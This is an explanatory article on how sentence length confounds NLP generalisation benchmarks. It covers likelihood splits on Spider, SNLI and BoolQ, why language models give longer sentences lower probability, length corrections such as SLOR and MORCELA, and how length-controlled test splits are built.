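# Length as a confound in generalisation benchmarks: why test splits are controlled for length and what they reveal

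## What does it mean for length to confound a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, used to measure and compare AI models. Researchers design many language benchmarks to test one ability, such as coping with rare words or with familiar words in unfamiliar arrangements. Problems that require such an ability tend to be long, and models often do worse on long problems whatever the problems contain. A low score could therefore mean that a model lacks the ability or that it struggles with length, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone. Length is then a confound, a property that varies along with the one under study and could itself explain the result.

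### Training sets, test sets and the ways to divide them

A model can get the examples it was trained on right from memory, so researchers need other examples to measure how well it learned the task. They therefore divide a dataset into a training set and a test set, a division called a test split. Most researchers also set aside a development set for tuning the model and choosing between versions of it, so that the test set stays unused until the end.

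The simplest way to divide a dataset is at random. The training and test sets then have the same distribution, with roughly the same share of rare words and long sentences. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) describes random splits as common practice for decades and explains why researchers grew uneasy with them. A model can do very well on a random split by using rules of thumb that happen to hold throughout the dataset, or by recalling training examples that closely resemble the test ones.

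*Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a clear example of a confound in older datasets for turning questions into database queries. These datasets held about four to ten rewordings of the question for each query, and the usual split by question put rewordings of the same question in both the training and test sets. A model had therefore already seen the test query in training and only had to pick it from memory.

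The remedy is to make the training and test sets differ on purpose. Yu and colleagues put each database in only one set, with 146 for training, 20 for development and 40 for testing, so every test question concerns a database new to the model. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) used a cruder rule, putting roughly the longest tenth of the sentences in the test set. They also tried an adversarial split, in which a program searches for a test set as different as possible from the training set. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of evaluation practice, points out that no single choice is correct for every purpose.

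A random split tends to balance every property of the examples between the training and test sets, including properties nobody thought about. When a researcher instead splits the examples by one property, any others correlated with it also tend to differ between the sets. Length can easily be one of them, since it correlates with many properties.

Researchers can also control only the data they can see. Most current models learn first from a vast body of online text (pretraining) and then from the training set of a particular task (fine-tuning). The exact contents of the pretraining data are mostly unknown to outsiders, and *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy* (2025) argues that this makes it hard to guarantee that a test set is new to a model. When researchers re-split a dataset and fine-tune a pretrained model on one part, the split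 controls only what the model sees during fine-tuning.

### The datasets and how researchers score them

Much of the evidence on length comes from six datasets. Four of them involve semantic parsing, in which a model translates a sentence into its logical form, a formal expression such as a database query.

- Spider: 10,181 questions about 200 databases, which college students wrote together with the matching queries in SQL, a standard database language.
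- SNLI: Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 pairs of sentences, and a model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.
- BoolQ: Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *BoolQ*, gathered 16,000 yes/no questions from Google searches, each with a Wikipedia passage that holds the answer.
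- SCAN: Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, wrote a small grammar that yields 20,910 commands such as "jump left", each with the sequence of actions that carries it out.
- CFQ: Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, generated 239,357 questions, many of them about films, with queries to a large knowledge base.
- COGS: Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, generated English sentences with their logical forms, and held back certain combinations for the test, so that a word like "hedgehog" is only ever a subject in training and then turns up as an object.

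SCAN, CFQ and COGS mainly test compositional generalisation, the correct handling of new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. Keysers and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and is then tested on "Who produced Inception?", which combines familiar parts in a new way.

The usual score in semantic parsing is exact-match accuracy, which counts an output as correct only if it matches the target in full. One of the easy questions in Spider is "What is the number of cars with more than 4 cylinders?", and the correct query is `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM cars_data WHERE cylinders > 4`. A query with `>=` in place of `>` scores zero. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, judged this rule too strict for their purposes because some models differ only in how they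 space symbols, so they cleaned up the outputs before comparing them. Yu and colleagues compare the parts of each clause as a set, so the order of two selected columns makes no difference.

Even in these milder forms, the rule ties the score to length, because each additional symbol in the target is another chance to make an error. SNLI and BoolQ require a single label, so accuracy is the share of correct labels, and only the length of the input can affect it.

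### What counts as length

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens, usually leaving a common short word whole and breaking a longer or rarer one into several pieces. One text can therefore be longer than another in letters but not in tokens. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of word puzzles, had to separate the number of letters in a word from the number of tokens, since either might explain why models have trouble with long words.

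The choice of tokeniser can change which examples end up in the test set. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) measures document length with each model's own tokeniser, so the split differs slightly between models. Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, use a general-purpose word splitter, which gives every model the same split.

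It also matters whether researchers measure the length of the input or the output. Input length is the number of tokens a model receives, and output length is the number it has to produce. In SCAN, input length is a poor guide to output length. The command "jump around left thrice" has four words and requires 24 actions, while "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" has nine words and requires 25. Commands range from 1 to 9 words, and action sequences from 1 to 48 actions. Lake and Baroni split the data by number of actions because it varies more.

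The parts of an input can differ greatly in length. The average BoolQ question has 8.9 tokens and its passage 108. In SNLI, the first sentence of a pair averages 14.1 tokens and the second 8.3. Godbole and Jia match training and test examples on the length of the question in BoolQ and of the second sentence in SNLI, so the length of the passage or the first sentence can still vary. Similarly, in Spider, where a question averages about 13 tokens and a query about 21, matching questions on length does not guarantee that their queries match in length.

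Newer work also considers the length of the computation itself. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the models evaluate nested expressions through a series of calls and returns, and a threshold of 595 tokens of that working separates training examples from test examples. The split does not depend on prompt length, and a short prompt can require a long calculation.

### An invented example

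Suppose a model answers 90% of short items correctly and 50% of long ones, and no other property of the items affects its accuracy. In a random test set, 20% of the items are long, so the model scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%. A researcher then builds a "hard" test set from items with rare words. Such items tend to be long, so 80% of this set is long, and the model scores 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58%.

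Comparing the scores separately at each length leads to a different conclusion from comparing only the two totals, which would suggest that rare words lowered the model's score by 24 points.

| | Random test set | "Hard" test set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on short items | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Accuracy on long items | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Share of long items | 20% | 80% | |
| Accuracy on all items | 82% | 58% | 24 points |

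Rare words cost this model nothing at all. The hard set simply has more long items in it.

When a model's accuracy at each length is the same in both test sets, the gap in overall accuracy equals the difference in the share of long items times the difference in accuracy between short and long items, here 0.6 × 40 = 24 points. The gap is zero if either factor is zero, so length confounds a comparison only when the test sets differ in item length and the model's accuracy also depends on length.

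In real cases, length may explain only part of the gap. If rare words lowered the model's accuracy by 10 points at every length, it would score 80% on the short items of the hard set and 40% on the long ones, or 48% overall. Of the 34-point raw gap, 24 points would come from length and 10 from the rare words. A confound can also hide a real effect. Suppose the hard set contained only short items, and rare words lowered the model's accuracy on them by 8 points. The model would score 82%, the same as on the random test set, so the rare words would appear to have no effect.

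The example is simplified in that it changes only the test set and keeps the same model. When researchers re-divide an existing dataset, each long item they move into the test set is removed from the training set. The model then trains on fewer long items, so its 50% score on them may drop further. Length can therefore lower the overall score both by adding long items to the test set and by making the model worse at them. Reweighting the final scores cannot fully undo this, which is a good reason to control for length when making the split.

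Comparisons after the fact are still useful. Godbole and Jia ran a calculation like the one above on Spider, using the dataset's four ratings of query difficulty in place of length. They weighted a model's accuracy at each rating on a random split by the mix of ratings in a harder test set, then compared the projected total with the measured one. *Imag-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for programs that make pictures from written instructions, has longer prompts at its higher difficulty levels. As a check, it compares the levels using only prompts of 50 to 77 tokens, about 100 from each level. Such a check covers only part of the benchmark.

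Some data leave little room for any kind of control. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* contrasts benchmarks that assemble artificial texts to a chosen length with LongBench v2, a set of questions about real documents, where length and difficulty naturally vary together.

### Three designs that are easy to confuse

A researcher might use a dataset of four questions to test whether a model can cope with rare words. A luthier makes stringed instruments.

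- How many singers are there?
- How many luthiers are there?
- What are the names of the singers who gave a concert in 2014?
- What are the names of the luthiers who repaired a viola in 2014?

A length split trains a model on the two short questions and tests it on the two long ones. This tests length generalisation, meaning correct performance on sequences longer than any in training. Because the split is designed to test the effect of length, length cannot be the confound. In SCAN, for example, Lake and Baroni trained models on all 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and tested them on the 3,920 that need between 24 and 48.

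Factors other than length can still confound a length split. Lake and Baroni note that their longer commands also join phrases that never occurred together in training, so length may not be the only reason a model fails on them.

An uncontrolled challenge split sorts examples by some other property without controlling for length. Suppose the researcher ranks the four questions by the probability that a language model gives to each, as in a Likelihood Split, and tests on the less probable half. Each additional word tends to lower a question's probability, so both long questions may well land in the test set, while the short question about luthiers stays in training. The researcher meant to test rare words but has accidentally split the questions by length.

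COGS has a milder version of the problem. Its training sentences nest clauses or phrases inside one another at most two deep, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced". Part of its test set nests them three to twelve deep. Each layer adds words, so the deeper sentences are also longer.

In a length-controlled split, the model trains on the two questions about singers and is tested on the two about luthiers. Each side has one short question and one long one, so any loss of accuracy must come from something other than a difference in length, at least for the text whose length the researcher matched. Because the model has trained on long questions, a good score does not show length generalisation.

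Plotting the lengths of the training and test items usually shows how a split was designed, which its name often does not. In a length split, the two ranges do not overlap. In an uncontrolled challenge split, they overlap, but the test range is shifted, usually towards longer items. In a length-controlled split, they nearly coincide. It is debatable whether they should coincide, since a long problem may be long because it is hard. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) raises this possibility for mathematics problems.

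## Why do language models give longer sentences lower probability?

Long examples tend to end up in the test set of a Likelihood Split, in large part because a language model calculates a sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words. Each additional word usually lowers the result, so a long sentence gets a low probability even when its words are ordinary.

### Every token lowers the total

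A typical language model works through a text from left to right. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. For a text of n tokens, where the vertical bar means "given",

log P(text) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + … + log P(token n | tokens 1 to n − 1)

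A sentence's log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities the model gives its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. No probability exceeds 1, so no log-probability exceeds 0. Each additional token therefore lowers the total, or leaves it unchanged if the model gave that token a probability of exactly 1. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* that a sentence therefore scores below any shorter opening of itself.

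A longer sentence can be more probable than an unrelated shorter one, but if it is much longer, its tokens must be much more predictable on average. A token's surprisal is its negative log-probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A surprisal of 3 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 20, and 8 nats to about 1 in 3,000. If a common sentence has 20 tokens that average 3 nats, and a strange one has 5 tokens that average 8, their log-likelihoods are −60 and −40. The model gives the strange sentence a probability nearly 500 million times higher, even though its typical token is about 150 times less probable.

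*Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* (Lau, Clark and Lappin, 2016) gives the example of a 16-word sentence about the firepower of hunting parties, which English speakers rated 3.69 out of 4 for naturalness on average. It occurs once in the British National Corpus, which has almost 5 million sentences, and a second corpus of that size would almost certainly not contain it, so its probability must be far below 1 in 5 million. Joining two good sentences with "and" also often produces a perfectly good sentence with a low probability, not much above the product of the two original sentences' probabilities.

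A better model would still give longer sentences lower probability. The probabilities of all possible sentences must add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more. English has no longest sentence, so nearly all of its good sentences must share a very small remainder. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that if a model gives even one ungrammatical sentence a probability above zero, infinitely many grammatical sentences must have a lower probability than that sentence.

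Godbole and Jia rank examples by this total. On Spider, the low-likelihood questions were so much longer than the rest that the lengths on the two sides of the split resembled those in a split by length.

### Why dividing by length goes too far

The obvious remedy is to divide the total surprisal by the number of tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of this average, so an average of 4 nats gives a perplexity of about 55. Godbole and Jia considered ranking examples by perplexity but decided against it because it over-corrected and moved short examples into the evaluation set. They report this in a footnote without explaining the cause.

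One likely explanation is that averages over fewer tokens vary more. Suppose each token's surprisal is drawn independently from the same distribution, with a mean of 4 nats and a standard deviation of 2.5. The average over n tokens then has a standard deviation of 2.5/√n, which is 1.12 nats for a 5-token sentence and 0.5 for a 25-token one. An average of 5 nats is 0.9 standard deviations above the mean for the short sentence and 2 for the long one, so on a normal curve about 19% of the short sentences and 2% of the long ones exceed it.

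If a dataset held equal numbers of 5-token and 25-token sentences, a test set of all sentences averaging above 5 nats per token would contain about eight short sentences for each long one, even though the tokens in short sentences are no rarer than those in long ones. This is because a single rare word can raise the average much more in a 5-token sentence than in a 25-token one. Real surprisals are neither independent nor normally distributed, so these figures are only illustrative.

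The start of a sentence probably adds to the length confound, because the model has little or no context for predicting the first tokens. If the first token has a surprisal of 8 nats and every later one has 4, a 5-token sentence averages 4.8 nats per token and a 25-token sentence averages 4.16. The short sentence looks less likely per token only because the first token's high surprisal is averaged over fewer tokens.

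Tokenisers can also distort the average. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), a study of how models learn to match verbs to their subjects, compared singular verbs that the tokeniser splits into two tokens with plural forms that it keeps whole. After the early stages of training, the two-token verb always had the higher average log-probability, so dividing by length was judged "too strong". A plausible reason is that the first piece of a word often makes the second nearly certain. If the two pieces have log-probabilities of −6 and −0.4 nats, their average is −3.2, which is higher than a one-token verb's −5, but their total is −6.4, which is lower. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), which also compares the probabilities of paired sentences, dividing by length replaces a bias towards short sentences with one that depends on the tokeniser.

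### Fine-tuning the scoring model

The strength of the link between length and likelihood also depends on the scoring model. Godbole and Jia scored Spider questions in two ways with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In one, they used the model unchanged and put the prompt "write a database question:" before each question. In the other, they fine-tuned it on Spider's questions. They split the data into three parts and scored each part with a model fine-tuned on the other two, so that no model scored questions it had trained on.

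They found that fine-tuning weakened the correlation between length and likelihood on Spider, though they give no figure. They attribute this to the model fitting the dataset more closely.

Stock phrases may explain why a closer fit weakens the link between a question's length and its probability. Many database questions begin with words like "What are the names of" or "How many". A model trained on thousands of these questions gives such words probabilities close to one, so adding several of them barely lowers the probability of the whole question. An unusual name or verb still lowers it a lot. The question's probability therefore depends more on which words it contains and less on how many there are.

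A hypothetical example shows how much fine-tuning could weaken the correlation between length and log-likelihood. Suppose questions average 13 tokens with a standard deviation of 4, and token surprisals average 4 nats with a standard deviation of 2.5, independently of each other and of length. Differences in length then contribute 4² × 4² = 256 to the variance of total surprisal, and differences between words contribute 13 × 2.5² = 81. Length therefore accounts for 76% of the variance, and its correlation with log-likelihood is −0.87. If fine-tuning halves the mean surprisal but leaves the standard deviation at 2.5, the contribution of length falls to 64, its share falls to 44%, and the correlation weakens to −0.66. The correlation weakens because the mean falls relative to the standard deviation. If both halved, it would stay at −0.87.

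Replacing the medium version of GPT-2 with the large one made little difference to the scores. The two models' log-likelihoods had a correlation of 0.99 without fine-tuning and 0.96 with it. Some of that agreement may come from sentence length, which affects both models' log-likelihoods.

### How linguists correct for length and word frequency

Linguists had the same problem when they tried to predict acceptability, which is how natural a sentence sounds to native speakers. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2015), in *Unsupervised Prediction of Acceptability Judgements*, found that acceptability hardly depends on a sentence's length, within certain bounds, or on how common its words are. Probability depends on both. "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but the second is less probable because "yak" is a much rarer word.

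The best-known correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which Adam Pauls and Dan Klein introduced in 2012 for another task:

SLOR = (p − u) / ℓ

Here p is the sentence's log-probability under the model, ℓ is its length, and u is its unigram log-probability, which is the sum of its words' log-frequencies in a large body of text, regardless of context. Suppose "yak" is a thousand times rarer than "cat", both overall and after "I saw a". Replacing "cat" with "yak" then lowers p and u by the same 6.9 nats, so SLOR does not change. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) explains that a sentence should score lower for a word that is rare in that particular position, but not for one that is rare everywhere.

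To test such corrections, Lau, Clark and Lappin needed sentences of varying quality. They used Google Translate to translate 2,500 sentences from the British National Corpus into Norwegian, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese and back into English, then asked online workers to rate the results. They later did the same with Wikipedia sentences and added 133 short examples from linguists. The table gives the correlation between the average human rating and several scores from a recurrent neural network, which processes one word at a time and keeps a running internal state.

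| Score | British National Corpus | English Wikipedia | Linguists' examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (no correction) | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| p / ℓ (length only) | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| p − u (frequency only) | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| (p − u) / ℓ (SLOR) | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

On the translated sentences, neither correction alone raised the correlation much, but together they raised it by 0.21 on the corpus and 0.13 on Wikipedia. For comparison, one person's ratings of the corpus sentences correlated at about 0.7 with the average of everyone else's.

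Hu and colleagues show that SLOR equals the average pointwise mutual information between each word and the words before it, which measures how much the context raises the word's log-probability. This helps explain why subtracting u is not enough. Context usually raises a word's log-probability in ordinary text, so without dividing by length, p − u is a sum of mostly positive terms. That sum tends to grow with length, so subtracting u alone can replace a bias against long sentences with a bias towards them.

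The linguists' examples show that a correction should not be applied everywhere. They all have fewer than ten words, so there is little variation in length to remove. For this network, both p / ℓ and SLOR did worse than the raw score on them. Simpler models that look only at the previous one to three words still gained slightly from SLOR. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) also found that SLOR worked poorly with its models, and added measures that correct for word frequency alone.

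Short test sentences can also inflate a model's score. Daultani, Vázquez Martínez and Okazaki (2024), in *Acceptability Evaluation of Naturally Written Sentences*, found that the usual acceptability datasets lean towards sentences of five to eight words. When they matched sentence lengths to those of natural writing, performance fell by up to 48 points on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

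### Estimating the correction

SLOR applies the same correction to every model. Tjuatja and colleagues instead estimate how much correction each model needs. Their score, MORCELA, adds two adjustable numbers:

MORCELA = (p − βu + γ) / ℓ

The number β sets the weight of word frequency, and γ adjusts the correction for length. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the formula is SLOR. The best values of β and γ are calculated from the coefficients of a linear regression that predicts human ratings from p/ℓ, u/ℓ and 1/ℓ.

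The comparison of MORCELA with SLOR used ratings of 1,450 example sentences from a linguistics journal and models from two families, Pythia and OPT. Each test used sentences left out of the fitting. MORCELA matched the ratings better than SLOR for every model. The largest gain in correlation was 0.17, for the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. Ratings from two random halves of the human raters correlated at 0.86, and the gain closed 46% of the gap between SLOR's correlation and that ceiling.

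The fitted γ was always positive for the Pythia models. Because the formula divides γ by length, a value of 10 would add 2 to the score of a 5-token sentence but only 0.4 to that of a 25-token one. SLOR, which divides by length without adding γ, had therefore scored short sentences too low, an error in the same direction as the one Godbole and Jia found with perplexity. Adjusting γ alone produced much of the improvement, and for the smallest Pythia models it could match the full formula, while adjusting β alone produced little or none.

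If the start of each sentence lowered its log probability by an extra fixed amount, γ would be positive, because adding a constant before dividing by length cancels that amount. However, a positive γ does not prove this explanation. Tjuatja and colleagues left the first token out of the Pythia scores, so the extra drop would have to come from the next few tokens. γ would also reflect any preference the raters had for short sentences.

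The value of β was below 1 and fell as the models grew. Larger models are better at using context to predict rare words, such as the name of a chemical compound in a scientific article, so their scores need less correction for word frequency.

Researchers have not settled on one formula for correcting for length. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a test of Romanian grammar, uses SLOR, while *CxMP* (2026), a test of whether models understand grammatical constructions, divides by the number of tokens. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that another length penalty, PenLP, works better than SLOR for some models.

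Even a good formula for length correction leaves much of the variation in probability. Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English datasets and scored them with GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. They measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscores a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, which would happen half the time by chance. Average log-probability and SLOR did best, but even they did not exceed 75%. Probability also depends on what a sentence is about. GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the equally long but incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

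When Hu and colleagues compared sentences only within matched pairs, which differ in little besides the error, the same models gave the grammatical one a higher probability about 80% of the time. Matching lets researchers control length by choosing sentences instead of fitting a formula. This matters for a dataset like Spider, which has no human ratings of how unusual each question is and therefore no data for estimating β and γ. So Godbole and Jia kept the total log-likelihood as their score and compared each question only with others of similar length.

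## How is a length-controlled split built?

Godbole and Jia build the length-controlled version of a Likelihood Split in five steps:

1. Choose p, the fraction of the dataset to hold out for evaluation.
2. Score every example with GPT-2, using the total log-likelihood of its text.
3. Count the words in each text and group the examples by length.
4. Within each group, take the fraction p with the lowest scores.
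5. Pool these examples into an evaluation set and train on everything else.

An ordinary Likelihood Split skips step 3 and ranks the whole dataset together. With step 3, the same fraction of each group goes into the evaluation set, so the training and evaluation sets have nearly the same mix of lengths.

The value of p differs widely between the three datasets. Godbole and Jia hold out 2,068 of 8,034 questions from Spider (26%), 20,000 of 569,018 sentence pairs from SNLI (3.5%) and 5,080 of 12,697 questions from BoolQ (40%). An SNLI test example is therefore among the least likely few per cent of examples of its length, while a BoolQ test example may be only slightly less likely than the median.

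A small p also requires large groups. If the program rounds down, a group needs at least 4 questions in Spider, or 29 pairs in SNLI, before one goes to evaluation. Very long sentences are scarce, so some lengths may contribute nothing to evaluation unless the builder merges neighbouring groups.

### Scoring pairs of texts

Each example in BoolQ and SNLI has two texts, and the likelihood of the second depends on the first. A question about goalkeepers, for example, is more likely after a passage on football than after one on volcanoes. For BoolQ, Godbole and Jia give GPT-2 the passage and an instruction to ask a question about it, then sum the log-probabilities of only the question's tokens. For SNLI, they give it the first sentence and the correct label, then score the second sentence. With the label in the prompt, a contradiction does not get a low score merely because the model predicted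 agreement.

The fine-tuned version also depends on how many parts, or folds, the builder divides the data into. Godbole and Jia chose three arbitrarily, before running any models on the task, and later tried five. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.90 on Spider, 0.96 on BoolQ and 0.99 on SNLI. In the length-controlled splits, 77% of Spider's evaluation examples and 89% of SNLI's stayed the same. Without length control, slightly more did, 80% and 92% respectively. One likely reason is that length affects both sets of scores in the same way, and ranking within groups removes that source of agreement. Someone who follows the same recipe with other settings will get a somewhat different test set, so it makes sense to publish the finished split as well as the code.

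### An example with ten questions

Suppose a dataset has five 6-word questions and five 15-word questions, and p is 0.2, so two questions go to evaluation. The table gives each question's log-likelihood, first as a total and then divided by its number of words.

| | Most likely | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 words, total | −18 | −20 | −22 | −27 | −31 |
| 6 words, per word | −3.0 | −3.3 | −3.7 | −4.5 | −5.2 |
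| 15 words, total | −48 | −52 | −55 | −60 | −66 |
| 15 words, per word | −3.2 | −3.5 | −3.7 | −4.0 | −4.4 |

Three ways of ranking these questions produce three different evaluation sets.

| Ranking | Totals of the two questions it selects | Average words, training | Average words, evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| By total | −60 and −66 | 9.4 | 15 |
| By average per word | −27 and −31 | 11.6 | 6 |
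| By total within each length | −31 and −66 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Selecting by the total picks two long questions. Selecting by the average per word over-corrects for length and picks two short ones. Bucketing, which means ranking questions within each length, picks one of each and is the only method of the three that gives the two sets the same average length.

Bucketing also assumes that every length contains the same share of unusual questions. The procedure never compares the short question that totals −27 with the long question that goes to evaluation, so the short one stays in training even though its average of −4.5 is lower. If a dataset's long questions did have stranger wording than its short ones, bucketing would still put only a fifth of the long ones in evaluation.

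The groups must also be narrow. Putting all ten questions in one group would be the same as ranking them by total. If a group runs from 11 to 20 words and each word lowers the score by about 4 nats, the longest questions will score about 36 nats below the shortest because of length alone. In the example, scores for questions of the same length vary by only 13 to 18 nats, so length would largely decide the ranking in such a wide group.

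### Other safeguards

Training and evaluation sets can also differ by accident in properties other than length. In Spider, the least likely questions might include the only ones whose queries use a certain function. A model could then fail because it had never trained on that function, even if it coped well with the question's wording. Godbole and Jia therefore swap examples between the two sets until every atom (a smallest part of a program, such as a function or variable name) in the evaluation queries also occurs at least once in training. These swaps ignore length, so the final Spider sets match in length only approximately.

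Godbole and Jia drop Spider's original rule that each database appears in only one set. The same database can therefore appear in both training and evaluation, so the new split mainly tests models on unusual questions rather than unfamiliar databases.

For SNLI and BoolQ, the examples with each label are split separately and the results are then combined. Without this step, if contradictions tended to get low scores, the evaluation set would contain too many of them and the training set too few. Accuracy might then fall because the mix of labels had changed.

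Finally, Godbole and Jia randomly divide the evaluation examples into a development set and a test set. They cite Csordás and colleagues, who found that models tuned without a development set resembling the test set tend to overfit, which makes them look worse at generalising than they are. The drawback is that researchers can choose the version of a model that does best on unlikely examples, so the test no longer measures performance under a completely unexpected change. For Spider, Godbole and Jia limit this advantage by choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of training steps on a random split and using the same settings everywhere.

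### Which length to control

Godbole and Jia match the length of the text that GPT-2 scores, because that is the length that affects the ranking. In Spider, this means they don't control the length of the SQL query. Even with length control, the evaluation queries were more complex than the training queries, according to a rating that counts features such as joined tables and nested statements. Complex queries are often longer, so some of the remaining difficulty could come from output length.

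Grouping the examples by both lengths at once would soon make the groups too small. With 20 question lengths and 40 query lengths, there would be 800 groups averaging about ten Spider examples each, and many would be empty.

In machine translation, the choice of which length to split on can matter. *Sequence Length is a Domain* (2021) trained English-to-Czech models on sentences from one range of lengths and tested them on sentences from others. When the ranges were based on the English input, the lengths of the Czech translations overlapped between ranges, and the results were harder to interpret. On the shortest test sentences, a model trained on the next range up scored higher than the model trained on the shortest range. The paper suggests that the overlap in output length explains this.

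*Shifted PAUQ* (2023) re-splits PAUQ, a Russian version of Spider, by the length of the SQL query, so that a model trains on shorter queries and must write longer ones at test time. This makes it a length split rather than a length-controlled one. The split ignores the length of the question, so a short question with a long query counts as a long example.

Researchers can also measure length in units of meaning. In *Compositional Generalization in Spoken Language Understanding*, Ray, Shen and Jin (2023) count slots, the pieces of information a voice assistant has to pick out of a request. "Show flights from Atlanta to Boston" has two slots, a departure city and a destination. They argue that the amount of information in a request depends on its number of slots and not necessarily on its number of words, although requests with more slots are usually longer.

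One length-controlled split was built from ATIS, a set of requests about air travel, and SNIPS, which covers entertainment, weather and restaurants. Training requests had at most two slots. Test requests were removed if their combination of slots occurred in training, and unfamiliar slot values, such as a new city name, were replaced with values from the training set. For ATIS this left 1,494 of 4,978 training requests and 163 of 893 test requests.

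A model based on BERT, an early language model, scored about 7 F1 points lower on ATIS and 5 lower on SNIPS when trained on the reduced data than when trained on all of it. F1 combines the share of predicted slots that are correct with the share of true slots that the model finds. The drop is hard to attribute to the number of slots, because the amount of data and the number of combinations also fell. On ATIS, the model scored 76 on test requests with two slots, a number it had trained on, and between 89 and 96 on requests with three to seven. These figures are rough, since there were only 163 test requests, but they suggest that new combinations or the lack of data caused much of the drop.

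### Other ways to control for length

Statisticians have long faced the same problem in medicine, where treated patients may be older than untreated ones. They have several ways to adjust for age, all of which also work for length.

| Method | What it does | What it assumes | What it needs from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucketing | Compares examples within groups of similar length | Differences in length within a group hardly matter | Enough examples in each group |
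| Matching pairs | Pairs each example with one of nearly the same length and drops the rest | The pairs still represent the examples of interest | A large pool with overlapping lengths |
| Reweighting | Counts some examples more than others until the mix of lengths is equal | The few examples of a scarce length are typical of it | Every length present on both sides |
| Regression | Estimates the effect of length with a formula and removes it | The formula has the right shape | Lengths that vary and overlap |

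Unlike a medical researcher, who usually cannot decide which patients received the treatment, a benchmark builder decides which examples go into which set, and can balance the lengths without discarding or reweighting any examples. This makes bucketing a natural choice for a split, while the other methods are more useful for comparing groups of examples that already exist.

Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, recommends that researchers choose comparison groups without looking at the outcomes, so they cannot pick groups that give the result they want. Godbole and Jia's method meets this standard because the split depends on GPT-2's scores and the properties of the examples, not on the accuracy of the models under test.

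Stuart cites William Cochran's 1968 finding, from work on smoking, lung cancer and age, that bucketing a single continuous variable into five groups removes at least 90% of the bias from that variable. If length alone caused a 24-point gap in accuracy between two test sets, comparing them within five length groups should leave a gap of no more than about 2.4 points. Cochran's result applies to comparing fixed groups, but a Likelihood Split probably needs narrower groups because length also affects which examples the procedure selects.

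The width of the length groups can change a conclusion. *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems in which a language model judged which answer was better. In computer science, one system won 57% of all comparisons, but 50% when the two answers differed by at most 200 characters and 45% when they differed by at most 50. In materials science, it won 55% to 59% at every width. The researchers had fixed the 200-character limit in advance, so they could not pick the most flattering width afterwards. At that limit, the system's advantage was not statistically significant in either field.

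Matching examples in pairs controls length more tightly but can discard most of the data. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) investigated whether a small language model represents reasoning problems differently from factual questions. In the first version of the dataset, token count alone distinguished the two kinds 96.5% of the time. Strict pair matching removed this difference but left only 20 examples. Nabi then drew on four datasets, with 97,477 distinct examples in total, and matched the two kinds within 10-token length ranges, which gave 400 examples. Length alone still identified the correct kind about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

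Nabi's data also show that matching on length leaves other differences. A simple classifier using only vocabulary still distinguished the two kinds 96% of the time.

Reweighting can keep all the examples, but the result may depend heavily on a few of them. In the earlier example of rare words, long items made up 20% of the random test set and 80% of the hard one. To give the random set the same mix, each of its long items needs a weight of 4 and each short item a weight of 1/4. By a standard formula, 100 items weighted this way give an average about as precise as 31 equally weighted items. Precision falls further when the two sets differ more in length.

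*Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes such a case in the training of reward models, which score answers so that other models can learn from the scores. The data were 74,508 pairs of a better and a worse answer, and a simple baseline weighted each pair by the difference in length. This gave very large weights to pairs with very unequal lengths, so the researchers restricted the method to pairs within one standard deviation and gave all others a weight of 1. The restriction removed the very large weights but left the pairs with the greatest differences in length uncorrected. Stuart notes that there is little guidance on where to set such limits.

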